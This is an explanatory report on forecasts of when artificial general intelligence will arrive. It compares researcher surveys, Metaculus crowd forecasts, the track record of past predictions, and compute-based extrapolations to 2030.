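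### Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

The longest series of surveys covers researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, from 2016, in which 352 of the 1,634 authors contacted took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the latest, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. The journal version came out in October 2025, so readers can easily mistake two-year-old opinions for new ones.

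The researchers estimated a date for either high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which concerns every task, or the full automation of labour, which concerns every occupation. For both, they were instructed to consider feasibility, not adoption.

| Year of survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
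| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved for six years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey from 2019, also found a 50 per cent chance by 2060, and the 49 respondents who had already answered in 2016 had not significantly changed their forecasts. The date then came forward by thirteen years in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 waves, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described the 2023 wave as the most recent large-scale expert survey, but its results may be badly out of date, given how quickly opinions shifted before it.

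Some of the researchers' predictions have already failed. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code, from a specification and examples, in about 2027, and a year later they revised this to 2025. Models could do it by 2024 and perhaps in 2023, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. But later surveys gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey.

The 50 per cent date in these surveys also comes from averaging all the responses, not from a typical respondent. Each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve through each person's three points, average the curves, and take the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 55, 50 and 5 per cent. The middle researcher's 50 per cent date is 2040, but the average chance by then is only 37 per cent,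 so the combined date is later. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the curve-fitting and the averaging require judgement.

Researchers in the 2023 survey dated HLMI to 2047, earlier than LEAP's experts in 2026 dated AGI, even though HLMI seems the harder milestone. HLMI includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, whereas LEAP's AGI only has to do non-physical work and may cost five times as much as people do. The earlier date may be partly because HLMI need only be feasible, while LEAP's system must be on sale and recognised by a majority of the panel. But those requirements would have to add a long delay to outweigh the extra time needed to automate manual work. More likely, the people on the two panels differ, or they are thinking less carefully about the definitions than the organisers did.

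### How the wording moves the answer

Grace and colleagues tested the effect of wording. They asked half of their respondents how many years it would take for HLMI to reach given probabilities, such as 50 per cent. They asked the other half how likely HLMI was within given numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. A consistent person would give the same forecast either way, but the first group's answers implied a 50 per cent chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the second group's within 34.

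The survey also included other ways to estimate a date. Researchers estimated what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. If a researcher thought their area had covered half the distance in ten years, it would need another ten at the same pace. The table gives the results of each method, counted from 2023.

| How the survey arrived at the date | Years to a 50% chance or to human level | Year |
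| --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI, with fixed probabilities | 17 | 2040 |
| Past progress in the respondent's own area, continued | 19 | 2042 |
| HLMI, both wordings combined | 24 | 2047 |
| HLMI, with fixed years | 34 | 2057 |
| Full automation of labour | 93 | 2116 |

The 17-year difference between the two wordings of the HLMI question is larger than the 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The change was still real, because even the later of the two 2023 answers was closer than the combined 2022 answer, which was 37 years away. The survey doesn't establish why asking about fixed years leads to later dates. Respondents may take a list that runs to 50 years as a sign that 50 years is a sensible time to wait.

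Researchers in all three waves put full automation more than sixty years after HLMI. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they describe two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. And before dating full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a job that is hard to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general.

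80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have been thinking of jobs such as the priesthood, where people will want a human. But they were instructed to ignore that kind of advantage, so this explanation holds only if many of them forgot the instructions.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* criticizes the wording of a LEAP question that offered only three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid progress. Respondents who expected less progress than the "slow" scenario described had no option that matched their view. This criticism applies to any claim about 2030 that relies on the three scenarios, but not to the 2050 figure, which comes from a different question.

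### Whether present methods are enough

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked its community how AGI might be reached, but not when. It published the answers in March 2025 in a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67 per cent worked mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research. About a fifth were students.

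Seventy-six per cent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. This figure may not cover all 475 respondents, because they could choose which topics to answer. Only a little over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, for example.

Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported the result as a verdict on scaling up large language models. However, the question was about "current AI approaches", which include more than language models. "Dead end" also changes the meaning, because a method that is insufficient by itself can still be part of a solution.

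An answer of "unlikely" is also compatible with AGI by 2030. Hassabis would have reason to give that answer if he thought continual learning needed a new idea, and he could still expect someone to have that idea next year. The survey does show that most of these researchers did not share Amodei's view that computing power, data and training time matter far more than new methods.

About 62 per cent of the survey's respondents thought that symbolic techniques, the explicit rules and logic that Marcus recommends, must make up at least half of a system that reasons at human level. Many AAAI members have worked on such techniques for decades, so they know the problems well but also have a reason to hope that the techniques will be needed. They answered before the agents and mathematical results of 2026.

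### Anthropic's staff and the public

In October 2026, Anthropic released two reports under the title "Working at the frontier shapes expectations for the future". One of them, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), compares the company's employees with the American public. In August, Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff and the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*.

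Ninety-one per cent of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public (44 per cent in a further survey in September). On average, staff thought AI would be able to do 75 per cent of their present work by 2030, while US workers said 28 per cent of theirs.

Neither is a forecast of AGI. A system could make one great discovery and still be unable to run a shop. Anthropic's staff also do work that suits AI unusually well, but this explains only part of the difference between their expectations and those of other workers. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that US workers in computing, engineering and science expected AI to do 33 per cent of their work by 2030. Among those who used AI regularly, the figure was 40 per cent, not much more than half of what Anthropic's staff expected.

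The two groups agree much more about the present than about the future. About a quarter of each thinks that current AI can design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. But nine in ten of the staff expect AI to be able to do this by 2027, against 38 per cent of the public. TecnoAndroid infers that privileged access to models can't be the main cause of the gap in forecasts, because such access should also affect opinions about the present.

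That inference is premature, because someone who has watched several unreleased models improve has learned mostly about the speed of progress, which is where the groups differ. The same pattern would also appear if Anthropic attracted people who already believed in fast progress, or if employees had come to believe in it after years among such colleagues. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Anthropic also sells AI, and its value depends on investors' expectations for future models, although employees have little to gain from exaggerating in an internal poll.

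The most important survey answers for forecasting AGI are about AI research. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* reports that the median Anthropic employee expected AI to be able to do 95 per cent of the work of developing a new model by the end of 2030. In the 2023 survey, the median researcher gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. The two groups plainly expect very different things from the next few years, although both forecasts could be right, because the last 5 per cent of the job may be the part that only a person can do.

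### Why the laboratories' leaders name earlier dates

Different definitions of AGI explain only some of the gap between the surveys' forecasts and the laboratories' earlier ones. Legg's 2028 forecast is for minimal AGI, which has to match an ordinary person, while LEAP's AGI has to beat nine in ten professionals in every office job. But Hassabis requires AGI to be capable of Einstein's discoveries and still expects it about two decades before the LEAP panel's median.

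The forecasts also concern different events. The head of a laboratory is usually talking about the first time a system has the ability, perhaps only inside the company. LEAP's forecasters must also allow for a commercial release, an acceptable price and a vote by their fellow panelists. Their figures include the chance that governments or companies slow the work down, which laboratory heads often leave out. These differences could easily add several years to a forecast, but are unlikely to add twenty.

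The age of the data explains much of the gap for the 2023 survey but less of it for LEAP, whose experts answered in the spring of 2026. But they answered before GPT-6 Astra and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Hassabis has moved his date earlier since then. The panel's next answers to the same question will show whether the experts have also moved their forecasts earlier.

Forecasts also depend on who answers. The laboratories attract people who already expect AGI soon, while most published researchers specialize in some part of AI, which 80,000 Hours notes doesn't make them good at judging trends across the whole field. Differences in background unrelated to expertise matter too. In all three waves of the researcher survey, people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America.

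In LEAP, superforecasters gave 2047 instead of 2050. If poor forecasting skill were the main reason for the late dates, their date should have been much earlier. However, superforecasters are skilled mainly at questions that resolve within a few years, and that skill may not carry over to a technology with no precedent.

Even after these allowances, forecasters disagree, and so do the researchers among themselves. In 2023 some researchers expected HLMI within a few years and others not for centuries, and their combined forecast gave it a 25 per cent chance by the early 2030s. The main dispute is over how long it will take to get from AI that can do a day's programming to AI that can do every office job. Most laboratory heads think that current methods, or a few new ones, will soon be enough to automate the remaining occupations, partly because AI will help with the research. The typical LEAP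 expert expects this to take another twenty years.

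## Forecasting crowds and how earlier predictions turned out

A survey records what people think in a particular month, and respondents rarely learn how accurate they were. Forecasting platforms encourage people to update their forecasts, and score them on the results. The best known for AGI is Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast on public questions. Two of its AGI questions have drawn about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters.

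### How Metaculus combines forecasts

On Metaculus questions about dates, each forecaster uses sliders to set a probability distribution over the years. Metaculus publishes a median of each person's latest distribution, weighted toward newer forecasts. As a rule of thumb, when n people have already answered, about √n new forecasts can move the published date substantially. With 1,900 forecasters that is about 44 people, so the date depends much more on a few dozen active members than on everyone who has ever answered. It responds quickly to news, but it can also change a lot when little has happened.

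Metaculus has also calculated a version of its crowd forecast that gives more weight to people who have been right before. Alexander reports in *Through a Glass Darkly* that, on 1,373 yes-or-no questions, the crowd did much better than a simple formula that estimates an event's chance from how often it has happened in the past. The crowd's advantage was smaller on the 56 questions about AI (0.88 points, against 1.25 for all questions). AI may be harder to predict, or Metaculus may have picked harder questions about it.

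Forecasters on those questions eventually saw their scores and could learn from them. The AGI questions stay open until the event happens or until about 2200, so nobody has yet received scores on them.

### What a system would have to do

The easier question concerns "weakly general" AI. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* gives its original criteria. The original criteria for the harder question appear in a copy on Manifold, another forecasting site, titled *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*.

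| | Weak AGI | General AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person, at the level of an old chatbot prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on sentences where common sense decides what a pronoun refers to | 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a broad set of exam questions |
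| Problem-solving | Beat three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems with the first answer |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

In both cases a single system must do everything, and must be integrated enough to explain, for example, how it answered an exam question.

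A system could pass even the harder test without being AGI in the ordinary sense. 80,000 Hours points out that the test doesn't require working towards a goal over a long period or having a new scientific idea, so a system could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs. But the model car requirement also makes the test too strict in one respect, because a system that could do all office work would fail if no robot could carry out its instructions.

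Some conditions have little to do with intelligence. The weak question allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and a model trained on much of the internet very probably exceeds that limit. A judge in a Turing test can also identify the machine by asking for something that AI companies forbid their models to do and seeing it refuse.

Many Metaculus forecasters apparently expect a machine far more intelligent than any person before someone demonstrates one that can build the model Ferrari, so they don't seem to treat the harder test as the higher level of intelligence. The latest medians, probably from mid-2026, are 3 September 2027 for weak AGI and 8 November 2030 for general AI. On a third question, the median forecast is that superintelligence will follow weak AGI after 28.1 months. Counting from September 2027, that means January 2030, ten months before general AI. This comparison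 is rough, because medians can't strictly be added this way and only 357 people answered the third question.

### How the dates have moved

The median forecast on the weak question was 2055 when it opened in 2020. As Alexander recounts, it fell to 2033 after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3, then rose by about 15 years for no obvious reason. It fell again in April 2022, when Google published a paper on its model PaLM. PaLM confirmed that models kept improving as developers used more computing power, though it was not a new kind of system. One of the site's top 100 forecasters complained that the crowd had been "wildly out of line with progress" before it moved. ChatGPT and GPT-4, which surprised almost everyone else, hardly changed the crowd's median.

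The median for the general question also fell, from mid-2057 to October 2031 within about a year, according to The Decoder. By then the weak median stood at January 2026, but that month passed without the weak question resolving. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020) showed a weak median of 17 October 2027 in October 2025. By mid-2026 the median date was only six weeks earlier, although models had improved a great deal. Either forecasters think models still lack some real ability, or they are waiting for someone to run a test that is awkward to carry out.

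The more recent forecasts for the general question come from copies of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) saved at different times.

| When | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
| Mid-2025 | November 2027 | July 2032 | December 2041 |
| October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |
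| Mid-2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |

The median forecast moved more than three years later during 2025, then moved most of the way back by the middle of 2026. Nearly all of the return came after February 2026, when the median was still 2033.

Two smaller groups have forecast the same event. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave it a 25 per cent chance of happening by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of especially successful forecasters who had studied AI closely, gave it about a 28 per cent chance by 2030. The groups used the same definition, but their dates for similar odds were 18 years apart. 80,000 Hours, which reports both forecasts, suspects that Metaculus and Samotsvety attract people who are unusually interested in AI. The superforecasters knew less about AI and answered before ChatGPT was released.

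### When a revision counts against the forecaster

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* follows individual forecasters instead of a crowd. The company, which builds AI forecasting tools, selected people who had published at least two precise forecasts with some range of uncertainty. The forecasts are for when AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, though some of the forecasters used a definition that only roughly matches this one.

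Between 2023 and early 2025, most of these forecasters moved their dates earlier. An exception was Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher known for long timelines. During 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, his colleague Eli Lifland, Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus crowd all moved their dates later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. From January to April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of them have moved their dates earlier again since then.

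Hassabis's repeated moves raised the problem of revisions that a forecaster could have predicted. To avoid it, her probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to give later. Suppose she gives AGI by 2030 a 30 per cent chance, and thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that next quarter's models will persuade her to say 40. Then in the remaining cases she must expect to fall to about 7 per cent:

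0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 6.7% ≈ 30%

If she can't imagine news bad enough to take her below 25 per cent, her forecast today should be 35.5 per cent, not 30. Expecting a small move in one direction is reasonable only if an unlikely move in the other direction would be much larger.

Forecasts can slip later without anyone making a mistake, because AGI's failure to arrive is itself evidence. The invented forecaster in the first section had a median of 2035 and gave AGI a 12 per cent chance by the end of 2028. If 2028 ends without AGI and she learns nothing else, she removes that 12 per cent and scales up the rest, which moves her median to about 2037. Her median would then be nine years away, as it was when she started. This is a little like Platt's law, an old joke named after the writer Charles Platt, which says that human-level AI is always 30 years away.

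Repeatedly moving a forecast earlier is harder to excuse, because the passing of time without AGI should by itself move the forecast later. In November, many people moved their dates earlier after METR's report on Anthropic. Zvi argued in *Quickly, There's No Time* that they should have made much of that change months before, when the companies themselves were describing how fast their work was going.

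The tracker is weaker evidence of such a fault than it looks. Its forecasters read the same news and one another's posts, so when they all revise their forecasts in the same direction, they may be reacting to one surprise rather than making fifteen separate mistakes. The direction also changed twice in three years, and nobody could have predicted those changes by assuming that the last trend would continue. But in April the tracker's author felt he knew which way he would next revise his own forecast, which by his own account was a reason to revise it immediately.

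### Predictions that were too early

People have been predicting human-level AI since the field began, and many of their dates have passed. In 1958 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. That took until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do, which has still not come true four decades after the deadline.

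Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for patterns in such forecasts in a 2012 paper, *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing to*. They used a database of 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these 95 predicted it would arrive 15 to 25 years later, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'.

A forecaster's age is not a reason to dismiss an optimistic date, though some people attribute such dates to the forecaster's wish to live to see the event. Armstrong and Sotala compared AI predictions with how long each forecaster could expect to live, and found dates scattered widely both before and after their expected death. The pattern they were testing, later named the Maes–Garreau law, comes from a list that Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made in 1993 of colleagues who had predicted that people would copy their minds into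 computers. The dates fell at about the time each colleague would turn seventy, just soon enough to save them from dying.

Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI by 2029 is still unresolved. He later bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a demanding Turing test by then. For years most researchers thought this date absurdly early, but it is now only about a year before the Metaculus median for general AI. Kurzweil based his argument on the growth of computing power, which turned out to matter. His date was also exactly 30 years away when he chose it, which fits Platt's law. Even if he proves right, so many people have predicted a year that someone was likely to pick the correct one.

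More recent predictions have also come too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades well-known public forecasts. Of the five it had settled by September, four had missed. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's warning that radiologists would be obsolete and Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025. Five is a very small sample, and the site picks the most publicized claims, which are not usually the most careful.

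### Predictions that were too late

Forecasts of specific abilities have recently erred in the opposite direction, above all in mathematics. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts alone and then in teams, where they tried to persuade one another. One question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The median superforecaster said 2035 and gave a 2.3 per cent chance of it happening by 2025, while the median expert said 2030 and gave an 8.6 per cent chance. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind model scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold.

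| Milestone | Who predicted it, and when | Predicted | Happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World chess champion | Simon and Newell, 1958 | By 1968 | 1997 |
| Any work a person can do | Simon, 1965 | By 1985 | Not yet |
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | AI researchers, 2016 | 2020 | Not by 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay | AI researchers, 2016 | 2023 | 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay | AI researchers, 2022 | 2025 | 2023 |
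| Win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2035 | 2025 |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, 2024 | About 2054 | 2026 |

The two rows about history essays come from surveys that used the same questions six years apart. When Alexander graded the 2016 answers in 2023, six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six had come later, which is about what one would hope for. In the 2022 survey, nine milestones came early and none late. The researchers had given eight of those nine less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving so early. They predicted expert-level poker for 2027, although a program had already beaten champions in 2019.

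Alexander's explanation is that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, regardless of when they are asked. They give a task that seems hard but not impossible five to ten years. In 2016 that happened to be right for many tasks, but by 2022 several were only months away. Between the two surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later, half as far as it would have if people had kept giving the same number of years. The researchers were also poor at guessing the order in which AI would master the tasks. The correlation between their order and the real one was 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no better than chance.

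The last row of the table shows the largest error. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers answered a question about when AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their forecast was about 28 years too late, for an event less than two years away. Todd, who is unusually optimistic about AI, also did badly, giving it only a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

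He has also explained one of his errors, which other people probably share. In 2025 he expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. It had reached 94 per cent by September 2026. He had assumed that scores rise by a few points each year, but low scores tend to multiply. Going from 2 to 4 per cent is like going from 10 to 20, not from 10 to 12, so scores on a benchmark can stay low for a long time and then rise close to the maximum within a year or two.

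Todd and most other forecasters underestimated what AI models would be able to do, but they correctly expected that AI would not have large effects on economic growth or employment by now.

### What this says about AGI

Every AGI forecast whose date has passed has failed, and the rest are unresolved. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. With hundreds of questions, one can check whether events given a 30 per cent chance happen 30 per cent of the time, but this check doesn't work for the arrival of AGI, which will happen at most once.

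Good forecasters have also proved their skill only over much shorter periods. The research that made superforecasters famous found that they could judge events 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The end of 2030 is about 1,500 days away. AI forecasters don't solve this problem. One won the Metaculus Cup, a general forecasting contest, in September, but Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says researchers still need to find out how quickly this skill declines on less familiar kinds of question.

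Better forecasters would still face another difficulty, because the date of AGI depends on both how fast AI is improving and how far it still has to go, and benchmark results mostly show the speed. Suppose someone in 2024 thought AGI was 10 to 50 years away at the pace she expected, and progress then turned out to be twice as fast. Her range would become 5 to 25 years, with the latest date still five times as far off as the earliest.

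Simon underestimated how much work remained. By 1965 he had seen programs prove theorems in logic, which is hard for people, and he inferred that machines would be able to do everything else within twenty years. Some people who now expect AGI before 2030 reason similarly from AI's success at mathematics in 2026. Their case is much stronger than his, because current models are far less narrow than the programs of 1965, but success at mathematics still doesn't show how much work remains.

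The recent errors are a good reason to move a forecast earlier if it rests on the slow progress people expected in 2022, but they don't justify discarding every late date. Alexander warns that people who learn that forecasts are unreliable tend to correct them only in the direction they already preferred, and either side could use the table to do that. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's short-range forecasts in 2025, it found no clear relationship between how accurate people had been and how much long-run danger they saw. If a forecaster was right about this year's benchmarks, that is some reason to trust their forecasts for next year's, but very little reason to trust their view on whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050.

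## Extrapolating compute, algorithms and spending to 2030

Forecasters can also start from the resources that go into AI, because outsiders can estimate how many chips companies buy and how much money they spend. These resources are growing many times faster than the world economy, which can't last long because AI would soon need more money, electricity and researchers than exist. If AGI depends mainly on these resources, it is most likely to arrive while they are growing fastest. If it hasn't arrived by the time growth slows, which current estimates put around 2030, it is less likely to arrive in any given year after that.

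### The closing window

Benjamin Todd sets out this argument in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which came out in March 2025 and which he updated in October 2026. By AGI he means a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than people. His argument has five steps:

1. AI improves because developers use more computing power and better algorithms. They have recently applied both in four ways: larger pretraining runs, reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason, more thinking time for each question, and software that turns models into agents.
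2. The computing power available to train and run AI is growing about threefold a year, and the research workforce is also growing fast. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 in March 2025.
3. This growth can continue until at least 2028, because companies are already building the data centres and can afford them.
4. After that, money, chips, electricity and skilled people become scarce. Algorithms then improve more slowly too, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas and because each discovery makes the next one harder.
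5. If computing power and the workforce both grow much more slowly, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven.

Todd expects the turning point between 2028 and 2032. If AI by then generates enough revenue to fund its own expansion, or does enough of the research to make up for the shortage of researchers, progress would continue or speed up. Otherwise it would slow. Barring a major pause, he assigns a probability of roughly 40 per cent to AI transforming society within the next few years, 30 per cent to this happening later but before 2036, and 30 per cent to all other outcomes. He says his estimates can shift by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

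The five steps address when AGI is most likely to arrive, but not how likely it is to arrive. Someone could accept all five and still give AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 3 per cent chance of arriving in the five years after that. Todd's 40 per cent estimate also depends on other trends, such as the length of the tasks that agents can complete and AI companies' revenue.

### Growth rates and a worked example

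Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, publishes the most widely used growth rates. Most of the figures below come from its *Trends in AI*, as updated on 5 November 2026, and the power figure comes from its *AI data centers*.

| What is growing | Growth per year |
| --- | --- |
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5 times |
| Cost of training them | 3.5 times |
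| Total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre, since mid-2024 | 2.3 times |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips, since 2023 | 1.49 times |

Training compute has grown faster than chip sales partly because developers train for longer. Epoch AI finds that the length of training runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. Developers will reach that limit around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, unless developers used more chips to compensate.

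Algorithmic progress is harder to measure because it isn't sold in units. Ho and colleagues estimated it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They put models and benchmarks on a single scale, so they could compare models that never took the same test. They then combined these scores with data on training compute, estimated statistically how much of the improvement came from using more compute, and attributed the rest to better software. By this estimate, as Epoch AI summarises it, developers each year need only about a sixth as much training compute as the year before to reach the same capability.

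Multiplying the two rates gives the growth of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms:

5 × 6 = 30 times a year

30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 810,000 times in four years

For comparison, Todd puts the gap in effective compute between GPT-2, which in 2019 could just about stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, and GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 300,000 times. If both rates held until the end of 2030, the best models would be further ahead of today's than GPT-4 was ahead of GPT-2. But small changes in the yearly rates make a large difference over four years:

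| Compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Effective compute after four years | Years to repeat the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 times | 6 times | 810,000 times | 3.7 |
| 4 times | 3 times | 21,000 times | 5.1 |
| 1.5 times | 6 times | 6,600 times | 5.7 |
| 1.5 times | 3 times | 410 times | 8.4 |

The second row uses Todd's rates. The last two assume that compute slows to the pace he fears after 2028.

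The growth rates in the table also give an estimate of how much the yearly chance of AGI would fall if growth slowed. Suppose AGI needs some unknown amount of effective compute, and every tenfold increase is equally likely to be the one that reaches it. The chance of AGI in a given year is then proportional to the number of tenfold increases in that year. Growth of 30 times a year is about one and a half tenfold increases, and growth of 4.5 times, as in the last row, is about two-thirds of one. The yearly chance would therefore fall by a little more than half. AGI would still be quite possible in the 2030s, so "by 2030 or not for decades" is too strong a conclusion.

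The rate of algorithmic progress is the least certain number here. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier standard estimate of 3× a year, which covers pretraining from 2012 to 2023, and finds 16× to 60× a year for models from 2023 to 2025. The higher range measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing model's capabilities falls, so it may not be a good measure of how fast the best models improve.

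Multiplying the rates also assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale, which is doubtful. The Transformer, the network design behind current language models, replaced an older design in 2017 and 2018. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, its advantage over that design grows with scale. Some apparent algorithmic progress therefore depends on having more compute.

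### Two earlier extrapolations

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now at METR, made the most influential early forecast of this kind in 2020. To forecast transformative AI, she first estimated the compute needed to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020. Since no such system existed, she used biology as a guide and called her estimates biological anchors.

Her lowest anchor was a human childhood and youth. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second and takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to mature, the total is 10²⁴ operations. Her highest anchor was evolution, at about 10⁴¹ operations, which counts the computation done by all our ancestors' nervous systems. Most of the estimates in between assumed a model that needs about as much computation to run as a brain does, and estimated its training needs from experience with neural networks.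 She weighted each anchor, then projected when cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets would bring each amount within reach. The median date was about 2050.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate research would be transformative enough. Her lowest anchor, to which she had given a weight of only 5 per cent, has failed as a forecast when taken alone. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times that anchor, and did not transform the world. A larger error made her forecast too late. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, whereas a sixfold yearly gain halves it in under five months. By early 2026, the central estimates of compute-based models were in the 2030s, according to Sarma and colleagues.

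Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a forecast that didn't rely on biology in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He measured progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and estimated that compute and algorithms were each contributing about half an order of magnitude a year, so that effective compute grew tenfold annually. He also counted gains from "unhobbling", meaning changes such as tools and longer thinking that let a model use abilities it already has. He expected another jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 by the end of 2027, and thought it strikingly plausible that models could then do the job of an AI researcher. The essays also include an early version of the closing-window argument, which he called "this decade or bust".

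His deadline is still a year away. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI describes its best internal model as able to do the work of a human intern. That is well short of a researcher, but closer than most people expected in 2024. He was right that chatbots would become agents and that data centres would reach about a gigawatt around 2026. But he expected training compute to grow by two to three orders of magnitude between GPT-4 and the end of 2027. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 1.4 orders of magnitude more than GPT-4.

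### How much compute the best models use

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan wrote that recent gains have come mainly from algorithmic progress, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations. His co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) points out that the 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

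A model trained with 10²⁶ operations used five times as much compute as GPT-4, which came out more than three years earlier. Compute therefore grew less than 1.7 times a year, close to the pace Todd fears after 2028. The comparison is rough, because the models come from different companies and GPT-4 was unusually large for its time. Still, training runs for many of the best models seem to have grown slowly while progress was very fast. If so, slower growth in training compute need not slow progress as much as the argument assumes.

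These figures also imply that developers have a large reserve. The biggest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has the capacity of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the whole site worked on one model for 100 days at 40 per cent of full speed, it would perform:

1.5 million × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 5 × 10²⁷ operations

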